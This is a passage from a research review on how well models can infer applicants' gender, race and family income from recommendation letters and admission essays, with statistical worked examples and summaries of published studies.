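| What the comparison accounts for | How much shorter first-generation students' letters were |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 2.36 sentences |
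| Race, sex and income as well | 1.12 |
| School type, and the counselor's workload and experience | 0.60 |
| The individual counselor | 0.49 |
| The individual counselor, among students with high test scores | 0.45 |

The raw gap is nearly 10% of an average letter, and four-fifths of it disappears by the last row. Over half disappears once the comparison accounts for race, sex and income, although adding the controls in a different order would change how much of the reduction is attributed to each.

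The fourth comparison gives every counselor a separate baseline, so it compares only students who share a counselor. Suppose a private-school counselor writes 30 sentences for each of ten students, two of them first-generation, and a public-school counselor writes 20 sentences for each of ten students, eight of them first-generation. Letters for first-generation students average 22 sentences and letters for the others average 28, although neither counselor treats the two groups differently. Comparing students within each counselor gives a gap of zero.

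The last comparison includes only students at or above the 95th percentile on the SAT or ACT, roughly 1430 on the SAT. This is a crude way to account for a student's record, and it provides no evidence about students with lower scores.

Other groups differ in which topics their letters cover as well as in length.

| Group, compared with | Letter length | Personal qualities | Academics | Extracurriculars |
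|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | Slightly longer after controls | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Students with a fee waiver, others | Slightly longer after controls | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Private school, public school | About 20% longer | More | More | More |
| Asian American, White | Not shorter in most comparisons | Slightly fewer | Far more | Fewer |
| Black, White | Shorter, but no significant gap among high scorers | 0.56 sentences more among high scorers | Fewer at first, more among high scorers | Fewer |
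| Latino, White | Shorter, but no significant gap among high scorers | 0.12 sentences more among high scorers | Fewer at first, more among high scorers | Fewer |

Students with low family income qualify for a fee waiver, and counselors may use their letters to explain hardship at home. Those sentences seem to replace others, which Kim and colleagues call "crowding out". Private-school students also get more sentences about personal qualities, but their letters are about five sentences longer, so nothing else has to be left out.

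Counselors wrote more about science and mathematics for Asian American students, and more about leadership but less about intellectual promise for Black students. When Kim and colleagues compared high-scoring students who had the same counselor, they found no significant difference between Black and White students in how much the letters discussed intellectual promise. In this comparison, letters for Black and Latino students still had fewer sentences about athletics.

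Women's letters contained more about the arts, the humanities and leadership, and less about science, athletics and intellectual promise. The leadership gap was surprisingly large, at 50 to 60% of the average number of leadership sentences in every comparison. Pronouns may explain part of it. The human readers saw sentences with the pronouns left in, and if the algorithm processed the same text, "she is a natural leader" and "he is a natural leader" had slightly different embeddings and could have been assigned to different clusters. The readers agreed with the algorithm equally well for both sexes, but only 4% of sentences are about leadership, so a test of 100 sentences would include about four of them.

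### Letters from teachers

Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Applying Data Science Techniques to Promote Equity and Mobility in Education*, includes a companion study of letters by 540,000 teachers for 1.6 million students applying to 800 institutions. Kim compared students with the same teacher and accounted for their academic and extracurricular records, which the counselor study did only in part.

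Kim and colleagues conclude that teachers were about equally positive about every group, but that the topics they wrote about varied much more. Black students' letters had somewhat fewer positive sentences and slightly more negative ones, and they emphasized community engagement and leadership over academics. Asian American students' letters were slightly more positive than White students' and said more about science and extracurricular activities and less about intellectual promise. Accounting for students' records reduced the differences in topic but did not eliminate them.

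Most older studies looked for bias in the strength of praise, but the subject matter of these letters probably reveals more about race and gender to a predictive model.

### Bias, activities or schools

Some of the gaps may come from biased writers, who see or remember different things about equally accomplished students. But students also do different things. *Inequality Beyond Standardized Tests* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyzed activity descriptions in 6,054,104 applications and found that White, Asian American, wealthier and private-school students reported more activities and more top leadership roles. Even an unbiased counselor would mention athletics when describing a varsity captain.

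American schools have 385 students per counselor on average, well above the recommended 250. Private-school counselors spend about 65% more time on college advising than public-school counselors do. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that counselors at large public schools were the most likely to reuse text across letters.

A raw comparison, like the one in Trix and Psenka's study, mixes all these causes. Comparing students who share a counselor removes differences between schools and between writers' usual styles, which can be large. Baxter, Brock and colleagues (1981) found more agreement between one writer's letters about two applicants than between two writers' letters about the same applicant. But even among students who share a counselor, a gap can reflect bias, real differences between the students, or both. The counselor study did not account for whether a student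 played a sport, so its gap in athletics sentences is weak evidence of bias. Kim's controls for activities make bias a more plausible explanation of the remaining gaps in teachers' letters, but an application form can't include everything a teacher has seen in class.

An experiment could separate bias from other causes of differences between letters by giving recommenders identical records under different names. Mao and colleagues did this with ChatGPT as the writer, so we can't tell from their results how teachers would behave.

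A model that predicts race or gender from letters across the whole applicant pool, without information about who wrote them, can use the entire raw gap, including the part that comes from schools. Among applicants to elite colleges, 44% of White students and 24% of Asian American students attended private schools, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. A model that perfectly identified private-school letters would therefore get an AUC of 0.60 from that alone for telling White applicants from Asian American ones, even if no counselor was biased. Kim and colleagues note that private schooling may also explain why human readers at Harvard gave Asian American applicants weaker ratings for their counselor letters.

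### How small gaps add up

The gap in grindstone words between women and men in economics is too small to reveal an individual candidate's gender. If grindstone words occur independently at a steady rate, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.54. In real letters such words probably cluster, which would lower the AUC further.

Many such gaps can still add up, as in the Pinterest example, but they add less when they overlap. Suppose a model has k cues, each with a gap of d standard deviations in the same direction, and every pair of cues has a correlation of r. If the counts roughly follow bell curves, the best combination of the cues has a gap of

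D = d × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) )

Here are the results for cues with a gap of 0.15:

| Number of cues | AUC if the cues are independent | AUC if every pair has a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

If cues have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, even an unlimited number of them can't give more information than ten independent cues. Words of praise are likely to be correlated, since a recommender who writes "diligent" will often write "hardworking" too. Cues from different sources, such as a sport, a school's letter style and a phrase of faint praise, should overlap less, so each one adds more information.

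DistilBERT's macro recall of 0.573 on the altered residency letters corresponds to a combined gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. Six independent cues, each as large as the grindstone gap, would produce a combined gap of that size. If each pair of cues had a correlation of 0.1, it would take about 14.

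## Gender and family income in personal essays

Models predict gender much better from personal essays than from recommendation letters with the explicit cues altered, even though applicants write about themselves as "I".

Applicants reveal their gender in what they write about their lives. Some state it by calling themselves a girl or a Latina, or by describing life as the oldest daughter. Others mention activities that are much more common among one gender, such as cheerleading. Changing every "she" in an essay to "he" would mostly change the gender of other people, such as mothers and coaches, and would leave most of the cues about the applicant.

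### Predicting gender and income from single essays

Alvero and colleagues analyzed 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to a large public university system in the 2015–16 and 2016–17 admission cycles. All of them identified as Latino, because the data came from a larger study of young Latino people. The classifiers therefore couldn't use differences between Latino applicants and others, but their accuracy might differ in a mixed pool.

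The researchers trained three classifiers to predict, from a single essay, the writer's gender and whether their family's income was above or below the median of about $43,000. The first, naive Bayes, compares how often each group uses each word. The second, logistic regression, learns a coefficient for every word. The third was a neural network with one hidden layer of 150 units, which is very small by current standards.

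| | 2015–16 essays | 2016–17 essays | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: Naive Bayes | 73.3% | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| Gender: logistic regression | 79.4% | 75.1% | 77.2% |
| Gender: neural network | 79.9% | 75.3% | 77.5% |
| Income: Naive Bayes | 65.0% | 62.9% | 63.2% |
| Income: logistic regression | 67.9% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Income: neural network | 68.9% | 65.4% | 66.7% |

The base rates are 50% for income and 58% for gender, although the researchers' counts of applicants imply that about 61% were women. An accuracy of 77.5% for gender is a large improvement over either figure. If it is a true accuracy, it corresponds to a combined gap between women and men of about 1.4 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.85. The gap for the altered residency letters was 0.37 standard deviations.

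These figures need some caution. The paper's introduction gives 74% for income, which doesn't match the table or the paper's conclusion. The researchers also call the figures accuracies but describe them as average F1 scores, without saying whether F1 covers one class or both. If it covers one, a model that always predicted that income group would score 66.7%, the same as the neural network. They also left out applicants who reported incomes below $10,000, partly because accuracy rose without them. Some of those applicants had apparently entered their income in thousands of dollars. Later work on a broader pool supports the income result, which would be shaky on its own.

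### Words that one group uses more

Naive Bayes was the least accurate of the three, but it is the easiest to inspect. For each word w, it estimates the share of all the words in a group's essays that are w. Dividing one group's share by the other's gives the frequency ratio:

FR(w) = P(w | group 1) / P(w | group 2)

Alvero and colleagues report a ratio of 41.5 for "softball", meaning that women used the word 41.5 times as often as men, relative to the total number of words each group wrote. A single use of the word should therefore multiply the odds that the writer is a woman by 41.5. If the odds start even, they become 41.5 to 1, a probability of 41.5/42.5, or 98%.

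| Word | Commoner among | Frequency ratio | Probability after one use, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| softball | Women | 41.5 | 98% |
| latina | Women | 39.3 | 98% |
| baseball | Men | 14.8 | 94% |
| chess | Men | 9.7 | 91% |
| daughter | Women | 7.9 | 89% |
| eagle | Applicants above median income | 7.0 | 88% |
| undocumented | Applicants below median income | 6.5 | 87% |
| rent | Applicants below median income | 5.6 | 85% |

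"Latina" normally indicates both ethnicity and gender, but everyone in this pool is Latino, so here it indicates only gender. "Eagle", presumably from Eagle Scout, is on two of the researchers' lists. Men used it 11.9 times as often as women, and applicants with above-median incomes used it seven times as often as the rest, so one word can be a proxy for both gender and income.

The strongest income words have much lower ratios than the strongest gender words, which helps explain why income was harder to predict. Poorer applicants wrote more about immigration, bills and wages, and richer ones more about scouting, rowing and Switzerland. Some words on the poorer applicants' list are close to direct statements of income, such as "ETS", which stands for Educational Talent Search, a federal program that helps low-income students get into college.

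### How Naive Bayes combines weak clues

Most essays contain neither "softball" nor "undocumented", so a classifier has to rely on weaker words. Naive Bayes starts with the odds implied by the sizes of the two groups and multiplies them by the frequency ratio of every word in the essay, once for each use:

odds of group 1 = starting odds × FR(word 1) × FR(word 2) × FR(word 3) × …

If an essay contains ten words that women use only 1.2 times as often as men, even odds that the writer is a woman rise to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

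The multiplication is valid only if words occur independently within each group, and they don't. For example, "rent", "bills" and "wage" have ratios of 5.6, 3.7 and 3.6 for below-median income. If an essay uses each word once, naive Bayes multiplies the ratios to get odds of 75 to 1, or a probability of nearly 99%. But an applicant whose family struggles to pay the rent is likely to use all three words, so the second and third add little to the first. Repetition causes the same problem. Five uses of "softball" give odds of 41.5⁵, or about 123 million to one, even though the last four add almost no information.

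Naive Bayes is therefore usually overconfident. This affects its labels less than its probabilities, because a label depends only on whether the probability is above or below 50%. It can still mislabel an essay when many words that carry overlapping information outweigh a few independent ones. For example, it would probably label a boy who wrote about his sister's softball team as a girl.

Logistic regression learns all its coefficients together, so it can give overlapping words less weight. It beat Naive Bayes by about six points on gender and three on income. The neural network can also learn that one word changes the meaning of another, but this added less than half a point on the combined data. Alvero and colleagues conclude that the problem is close to linear, meaning that adding up the evidence from individual words works nearly as well as more complicated methods.

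### What newer models can do

These results date from 2020, and the researchers say they might have done better if accuracy had been their only aim. Modern embeddings recover gender well from other kinds of text, including the redacted master's applications that Isley and colleagues studied. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) used embeddings and simple classifiers on Reddit comments and found gender and age easier to predict than personality.

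Newer methods don't always make better predictions from essays. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of predicting SAT scores from University of California essays. A topic model with ordinary linear regression had a typical error of 125 points, compared with 143 for a neural network that took account of word order. None of the embedding methods beat the topic model. The researchers didn't test gender, and they ran the tests in 2020 with the embeddings of the time, so the results are weak evidence about what a current model could do.

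A language model can also be prompted to identify a writer's gender without being trained on labeled essays. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o named a gender for only about 4 to 13% of student essays (not personal statements), but it was right in 86 to 96% of those cases. It may have answered only when an essay contained a strong cue. Its accuracy isn't comparable to that of a trained classifier, which has to label every essay, including those with no strong cue.

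The 77.5% is therefore best treated as a minimum for essays like these. A current embedding model trained on the same essays would probably do better, since it would also use word order.

### Family income, essay topics and SAT scores

*Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) uses a random sample of about 60,000 first-year applicants to the University of California, this time of all ethnicities. Each applicant wrote four essays of up to 350 words in November 2016. The researchers merged each applicant's essays into one document, which averaged 1,395 words.

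They described the content of each document with 70 topics, using a topic model that allows correlated topics. For style, they used 89 measures from the word-counting program LIWC, including counts of commas, verbs and long words. They then predicted household income and SAT scores for applicants left out of the training data. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1.

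| Predictor | R² for household income | R² for SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.12 | – |
| Essay style | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Essay topics | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Topics and style together | 0.17 | 0.53 |

By this measure, the essays revealed slightly more about income than the SAT, which critics have called a "wealth test". Neither reveals much about an individual. If incomes and predictions followed bell curves, a model with an R² of 0.17 would place about 64% of applicants on the correct side of the median. That is close to the earlier study's 66.7%, so that figure is less likely to be a quirk of how the researchers calculated F1. The 2025 paper adds further support, since its style measures correctly predicted whether at least one of an applicant's parents had finished college 70.5% of the time, with the two groups nearly equal in size.

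No single essay topic explains much of the variation in family income. The topic the researchers labeled "China" had the strongest correlation with income, at 0.29, and so would account for about 8% of the variation by itself. Its example essay describes volunteering in Guizhou province, so the topic may be a proxy for national origin as well as income. "Seeking answers", which covers questions, books and astronomy, had a correlation of 0.28. Poorer applicants wrote more often about tutoring groups (−0.25) and time management (−0.23).

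The style measures followed a similar pattern. Applicants with higher SAT scores tended to use more commas and long words and fewer verbs, as did applicants with higher family incomes. However, the difficulty of the prose was only weakly related to income. Standard readability formulas explained less than 2% of the variation in income.

Some of these differences come from applicants' experiences, since few poor families can afford to send a child to Switzerland. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) attributes part of the difference to unequal access to writing help. AI may now be changing how much that access matters, as 30% of college applicants in a survey cited in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reported using it for their personal essays.

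Income only partly explains the relationship between essays and SAT scores. When Alvero and colleagues divided applicants into ten income groups and repeated the analysis within each, essays still explained 25 to 30% of the variation in SAT scores among the richest applicants and about 40% among middle-income applicants. The University of California decided in 2021 to stop considering SAT scores, but a model given the essays could still recover about half of the variation in those scores and some of their connection to income.

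### Women applying in engineering and biology

*Signaled or Suppressed* (Giebel et al., 2022) analyzed 60,000 University of California applications and compared prospective majors in biology and engineering, the two most popular and most gender-segregated fields. Essay topics were more strongly linked to gender among prospective engineers, and women applying in engineering wrote more about topics that signaled their gender than women applying in biology did.

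The researchers suggest that these women may be compensating for a choice that goes against gender expectations. An essay can't establish its writer's motive, and other explanations are possible. Women may expect engineering programs to value their presence in a male-dominated field, or they may have had more experiences in which their gender mattered, such as being the only girl on a robotics team.

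A model's accuracy at predicting gender can differ between majors. A university that tested a model only on its whole applicant pool might therefore underestimate how easily the model could identify women in engineering, where they are a minority and unequal treatment would be a particular concern.

### Prompts and word limits

The university system in the 2020 study changed its essay requirements between the two years. In 2015–16, every applicant answered the same two prompts and had 1,000 words in total. In 2016–17, applicants chose four prompts from eight and could write up to 350 words on each. The average essay shrank from 480 words to 312. Logistic regression became about four points less accurate at predicting gender and three points less accurate at predicting income, even though it was trained on more than twice as many essays.

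The shorter length could explain nearly all of this drop in accuracy. If every word added a little independent evidence, the gap between two groups would grow with the square root of the number of words. Cutting an essay from 480 words to 312 would then shrink the gap by 19%. For two equal groups, that would lower accuracy from 79.4% to about 75% on gender and from 67.9% to about 65% on income, which almost exactly matches the observed results. In real essays, the evidence from different words overlaps, so length alone probably caused a smaller loss, and the new prompts may account for the rest. Alvero and colleagues also note that many applicants wrote the later essays during the 2016 presidential election, which may have affected what they wrote about.

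Applicants now submitted four shorter essays totaling about 1,250 words, up from two totaling about 960. A model given all of an applicant's essays would have had more text, so the shorter essays didn't necessarily make the applications more anonymous.

The essay question also matters. *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the University of California study, separately analyzed responses to two prompts with the same word limit. One asked applicants to describe their most significant challenge, and the other asked how they express their creative side.

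| | "Significant challenge" | "Creative side" |
|---|---|---|
| R² for income, from topics | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| R² for income, from style | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| R² for income, from SAT scores | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| R² for SAT scores, from topics | 0.304 | 0.280 |

The topics of the challenge essays explained nearly twice as much of the variation in income as the topics of the other set. The challenge prompt seems to draw out information about money in particular, presumably because many poorer applicants answer it by describing hardship at home. Applicants chose their own prompts, so different people wrote the two sets, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap. SAT scores predicted income about equally well in both groups, and both sets of essays predicted SAT scores about equally well.

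Alvero's dissertation, *Language, culture, and systems of evaluation*, similarly found that the choice of prompt could narrow or widen the differences between essays by transfer applicants from community colleges and those from four-year colleges. A university could therefore make its essays reveal less about income by asking about creativity instead of hardship. But admissions officers would also lose information about hardship, which they may want so that they can judge an applicant's grades in context.

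## Race and ethnicity in personal essays

English pronouns can indicate gender but not race, so an applicant can write an essay without mentioning race. Some applicants state their race anyway, for example by writing about life as "a Black girl". Others reveal it indirectly, through a grandmother's advice in Spanish, the name of a neighborhood or a dish their family cooks.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a model can predict race from admission essays. Researchers have counted a few cues in application essays, but the evidence for other cues comes from individual examples or other kinds of text.

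| Kind of cue | Example | What researchers have measured in application essays |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Latina", "black student" | Share of each racial group using any of 38 phrases |
| Language | A sentence in Spanish | Share of Latino and non-Latino applicants using Spanish |
| Place | A neighborhood | How well essays predict features of the area around a school, for Latino applicants only |
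| Migration | "undocumented" | How often richer and poorer Latino applicants use such words |
| Religion, food | A verse of the Quran, a Moroccan pancake | Nothing by race, though published essays contain examples |
| Organizations | A Black student union | Nothing by race |
| Dialect | "She be working" | Nothing by race |

Dialect is probably rarer in application essays than in everyday writing, because applicants revise their essays and often have teachers correct them. Studies of how language models respond to dialect mostly use text other than application essays.

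### The Common App's search for 38 phrases

The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in June 2023 but still allowed universities to consider applicants' own accounts of how race had affected their lives. This gave applicants a new reason to write about race. *Application trends following the end of race-conscious admissions* (Kim, Armstrong et al., 2024) examines whether more of them did so, using Common App data on nearly six million US applicants from the 2019–20 to 2023–24 application seasons.

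The researchers searched each applicant's personal essay for 38 words and phrases and counted the applicants who used at least one. The list includes "asian", "latina", "african american", "tribe", "multiracial", "racial" and "ethnic". "Black" and "white" have many meanings unrelated to race, so the researchers counted them only before a noun such as "student", "girl" or "people".

The biggest change came in 2020–21, well before the ruling, when the share of underrepresented minority applicants using a phrase rose sharply and the share of other applicants doing so rose less. Kim and colleagues think the most likely cause was the national debate about race in the summer of 2020, just before that season began.

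Nothing similar happened after the ruling. From 2021–22 to 2023–24, use of the phrases fell by about the same amount among URM applicants, other applicants and those who didn't report a race. Among Native American applicants, however, it increased noticeably in 2023–24.

The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, published the 2023–24 figures for each group:

| Applicants | Share using at least one phrase |
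|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | About 20% |
| Asian | 15% |
| Black | 14% |
| Latino | 11% |
| White | Under 3% |

For URM applicants as a whole, the share was about 12%, roughly one percentage point lower than the year before.

Kim and colleagues looked separately at high achievers, whose test scores or grades were at or above the 95th percentile. In 2023–24, use of the phrases stopped falling among URM applicants in this group but kept falling among the others. The researchers suggest that high achievers may have known more about the ruling, or may have expected disclosure to help them at selective colleges. But Asian applicants account for most of the fall among the others, so part of the divergence may come from their becoming more reluctant to mention their ethnicity. The difference is small, and the researchers warn against reading much into it.

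One season may also be too short to show an effect. Kim told Higher Ed Dive (2024) that the effect might take another year to appear, or that some applicants might have reacted before the ruling. There are no newer figures for the phrases. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) mention in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* that they updated the 2024 analysis with the latest season and found "no substantive changes in trend", but they don't say whether the update covered the essays.

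### What the phrase search misses

The search is better at tracking changes over time than at comparing groups. "I am Asian" counts, but "I am Black" doesn't, because "Black" counts only when a listed noun follows it. "Mexican", "Chinese", "Nigerian" and "Navajo" aren't on the list. "Indian" is, but it can mean Native Americans or people from India. So the one-point difference between Asian and Black applicants could easily come from the choice of phrases.

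Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that the search can't show whose identity a phrase describes. For example, an applicant who writes "white people" may well not be white. The researchers argue that a major change in how often applicants write about race should still show up, because they used the same list every year.

The Hechinger Report printed excerpts from eight accepted students' essays, only two of which contain a listed phrase. In one of the other six, Jaleel Gomes Cardoso describes being "labeled as black" and says that "Blackness became my life". The search would find nothing in this excerpt, even though it makes the writer's race clear. In another, Kendall Martin, who wanted colleges to know that she is Black, writes about straightening her hair and learning to love her curls. The full essays may contain listed phrases that the excerpts don't.

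The study also left out supplemental essays, such as Cardoso's answer to a Yale prompt about belonging to a community. Manal A., whose parents are from Morocco, didn't mention her background in her main essay, but in her supplements she wrote about growing up with immigrant parents. A model given the whole file would therefore receive explicit statements of race more often than the 2024 figures suggest.

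### Spanish in application essays

Alvero and Pattichis (2024), in *Multilingualism and mismatching*, measured one of the indirect cues, the use of Spanish. They analyzed 276,768 essays from two years of applications to the University of California, including those of every applicant who identified as Latino and a random sample of the rest. They identified Spanish in the essays by combining machine translation with human reading.

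Among Latino applicants, 33% used some Spanish, compared with 15% of other applicants. A non-Latino applicant may write about a Spanish class or a job with Spanish-speaking customers, so using Spanish is far from conclusive evidence that an applicant is Latino. These rates give an AUC of 0.59 when the use of Spanish is treated as a single yes/no cue.

Lower-income applicants of Mexican and Central American origin were the most likely to use Spanish substantively and to translate it into English. Alvero and Pattichis interpret the translations as a sign that these applicants expected a cultural gap between themselves and admissions officers. A model could use this use of Spanish as a proxy for both national origin and income.

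How easily a classifier can use Spanish words in an essay depends on how the text is represented. TF-IDF treats "abuela", "mija" and "familia" as three unrelated, rare words, so a classifier has to learn about each one separately. A language model trained on a lot of Spanish can recognize the language even when those particular words never appeared in the classifier's training essays.

*Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (2024) found less Spanish, according to Thacker's *20% of UC Applicants Wrote in Spanish. ChatGPT Wrote Zero* (2026). Thacker gives a figure of about 20% for Latino applicants from California, but describes it sometimes as a share of essays and sometimes as a share of applicants. A share of essays could be consistent with the 33%, since each applicant wrote several. None of the roughly 26,000 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for the same prompts contained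 Spanish. Essays drafted by a model may therefore lack this cue, although both models are now old.

There seem to be no similar counts for Mandarin, Tagalog, Arabic or other languages spoken at home.

### Places and neighborhoods

*Social Influences on Textual Production* (Alvero, Luqueño and colleagues, 2022) used 254,820 essays by 83,538 Latino applicants from California to predict facts about the applicants and the communities around their schools. It reports that content and style were very strong predictors of nearly everything tested. A revised version of the paper, *The Death of the Author, Reconsidered*, adds that the writing of local applicants was closely related to the socioeconomic profile of their high school's ZIP code.

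An essay can contain information about a neighborhood even if the applicant never names it. Because American neighborhoods are often segregated by race, that information can also be a proxy for race. But everyone in the study was Latino, so the study can't show how well neighborhood information distinguishes Latino applicants from Black, white or Asian ones.

The models made the most mistakes with applicants who differed from the people around them. In the 2022 version, error rates were highest for low-income, first-generation women from areas with many white residents and lower median incomes. A model that relies on what is typical of a place will tend to mislabel such applicants, even if its overall accuracy is high.

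Migration is another cue that researchers have measured only among Latino applicants. Words such as "undocumented" separated poorer Latino applicants from richer ones in the 2020 study, but no one has published a comparison across races. No one has published one for the "China" topic in the University of California essays either, which the researchers compared with income but not ethnicity.

### Rare cues and universal cues

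Pronouns in a recommendation letter help a model predict gender both when they appear and when they don't. For example, a letter that never contains "she" is probably about a man. The absence of racial cues in a personal essay is less informative because most applicants of every race leave them out.

Take the 38 phrases. About 14% of Black applicants and 3% of white applicants use at least one, which gives

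AUC = 0.5 + (0.14 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.555

The table compares this with other cues. The last two columns start from even odds between the two groups. The rates for "she" and "black girl" are invented for illustration, and those for "she" are the same ones used earlier.

| Cue | Rate in each group | AUC | Chance of first group if the cue is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" in a letter (women, men) | 95%, 10% | 0.925 | 90% | 5% |
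| Any Spanish (Latino, other) | 33%, 15% | 0.59 | 69% | 44% |
| Any of 38 phrases (Black, white) | 14%, 3% | 0.555 | 82% | 47% |
| "Black girl" (Black, white) | 2%, 0.1% | 0.51 | 95% | Just under 50% |

Like "softball", a specific phrase such as "black girl" barely affects the AUC because so few essays contain it, and an essay without any of these phrases reveals almost nothing about the writer's race.

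Real applicant pools aren't evenly split between Black and white applicants. In 2025–26, 15.3% of the Common App's US applicants were Black and 44.4% were white, according to Hughes and colleagues, so Black applicants made up 26% of the two groups combined. If the 2023–24 rates of phrase use still hold, 62% of the applicants in these groups who use a phrase are Black, compared with 23% of those who don't. A model that treated any phrase as a sign of a Black applicant would therefore be wrong about more than a third of the applicants who used one, even with only two groups to choose from.

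The search can't separate Black from Asian applicants either, since 14% of one group and 15% of the other use one of the phrases. A model given the full text can do better because the text includes the specific phrase the applicant used.

Several rare cues together can predict an applicant's group better than any one of them. Suppose ten cues each appear in 10% of one group's essays and 2% of another's. One cue alone gives an AUC of 0.54. If the cues occur independently within each group, 65% of the first group and 18% of the second use at least one, and checking for any of them gives an AUC of 0.73. If the same applicants in each group use all ten, the AUC stays at 0.54.

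Personal essays probably vary in how much they reveal about an applicant's race or ethnicity. An applicant who writes about their heritage may mention a language, a holiday, a dish and a country in the same essay, which would let a model predict their race or ethnicity with great confidence. An essay about chess may mention none of these, leaving the model with little evidence.

### Predicting race from the whole text

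The University of California essays would have been a good way to test this, because the random sample that Alvero and colleagues used to study income included applicants of all ethnicities. However, they report in their 2025 paper that the original essays "have since been destroyed". Weerasinghe's *Conceptualizing Students' Identities in College Admissions Essays* discusses how applicants to California universities present their identities and calls for more computational work on the subject.

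The closest test, *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (Rothstein, 2022), used recommendation letters instead of personal essays. The University of California, Berkeley, provided the letters from a 2016–17 trial. Rothstein removed identifying details and measured how closely each letter resembled those for underrepresented applicants. Applicants whose letters scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 23 percentage points more likely to be underrepresented.

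Rothstein's "underrepresented" group, about two-fifths of the pool, also includes applicants who have low family incomes, whose parents didn't attend college, or who come from schools with low test scores, so this result doesn't isolate race. Much of the information was also available elsewhere in the file. An index of grades, test scores and similar data did better than the letters, with a 31-point increase per standard deviation. A letter index that Rothstein built to capture only what the letters added to the rest of the file gave a 5-point increase.

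Essays might add more information about race than letters do, since applicants can choose to write about it directly. But an institution that hides race from a model and worries about the essay should also check what the model can infer from the school, the test scores and the list of activities.

Studies of ordinary school essays suggest a weaker signal. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, a study of essay scoring, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) found that classifiers based on the language model XLNet only weakly predicted students' characteristics, including race and ethnicity. In *Racial and Ethnic Subgroup Representation in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o examples of student essays and asked them to infer the writer's race, then write new essays in the same style. The mix of races that the models inferred didn't closely match the real one.

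These results probably underestimate what a model could learn from admission essays. Students have much more reason to mention their families in a personal essay than in an argument on a set topic. The models are also several years behind current ones.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, GPT-4o did better at guessing first language, and was right in 75 to 87% of the cases where it gave an answer. First language overlaps with ethnicity, but many Latino and Asian American students grow up speaking English. The dataset also recorded race, but the researchers tested only gender and first language.

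A classifier that could detect Spanish would identify Latino applicants in the University of California pool with an AUC of at least roughly 0.59. Other cues would probably raise it, but nobody knows by how much. The best indirect evidence that the signal is limited comes from Lee and colleagues, who removed race from an admission model and found that adding essays and letters didn't restore the share of underrepresented minority applicants it selected.

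### How applicants decide whether to mention race

Applicants choose whether to include many of these cues, and the ruling made some of them think harder about that choice. *You Don't Want to Go Too Deep*, a paper presented at the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, draws on over eighty interviews with students who applied after the ruling and on their essays.

Some applicants hesitated to write about race. Students held back most often when they had little guidance on applying to college or weren't sure that race was central to how they wanted to present themselves. Many others made race or ethnicity a main subject. They usually treated it as part of their culture, connected it with family and values, and wrote less about inequality in society. Applicants of color worried about making their accounts of race acceptable to readers. White applicants wrote about their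 ethnic backgrounds or reflected on privilege.

This helps explain why the phrase search finds so little. An essay about a family's traditions may contain none of the 38 phrases, although a topic model or an embedding could detect the subject. The phrases are also a less reliable sign of the writer's own identity because some white applicants discuss race.

After the ruling, some students checked colleges' essay prompts for signs of a commitment to racial justice, or decided they wouldn't want to attend a college that rejected them for writing about race. Cardoso thought the topic had become risky, but he wrote about being Black because he wanted colleges to know who he was. Yale rejected him and Dartmouth accepted him.

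Klaryssa Cobian, another student in the Hechinger Report story, considered writing about sacrificing her Latino culture for her education but hesitated because of the ruling. She wrote instead about the beds, couches and car seat she had slept on as a child, so her essay probably reveals her family's income more clearly than her ethnicity. Indirect cues can be as deliberate as explicit ones. Francisco Garcia included nine words of Spanish from his mother and called them "the most intentional thing I did to share my background".

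For *What Stories are Being Told?*, Foster (2026) interviewed eight Black and Latino high school seniors and analyzed 16 of their application essays for the University of California. The students didn't want to perform trauma for admissions officers, and they left out parts of their family histories to protect their dignity. Foster calls this "strategic silence". The sample is very small, but the study shows that applicants may leave out hardship or race even when it has shaped their lives.

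Universities still influence these choices through their prompts. The consulting firm College Transitions estimated that in fall 2025 about 19 campuses removed or reworded their diversity prompts under pressure from the Trump administration (The Washington Times, 2025). Hundreds of others kept theirs.

If students with less guidance are more likely to leave race out of their essays, a model will probably identify race more accurately for applicants from schools with good college advising.

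## What essays and letters add to a model of admission decisions

A model may be able to recover gender and race from an application without using them to rank applicants. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who studied a selective university's 2022–23 applicants. They trained models to predict admission with and without each applicant's gender and race, added the essays and letters, and compared the applicants each model ranked highest.

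### Ten models of the same applicants

The university received 18,093 applications. Lee and colleagues dropped incomplete ones and those with missing or unreadable supplements or letters, which left 14,915. They turned the Common Application form, without the essay, into 303 features covering information such as grades, test scores, honors and activities. Thirteen features recorded gender and race, including sex, gender identity, underrepresented minority (URM) status and racial background.

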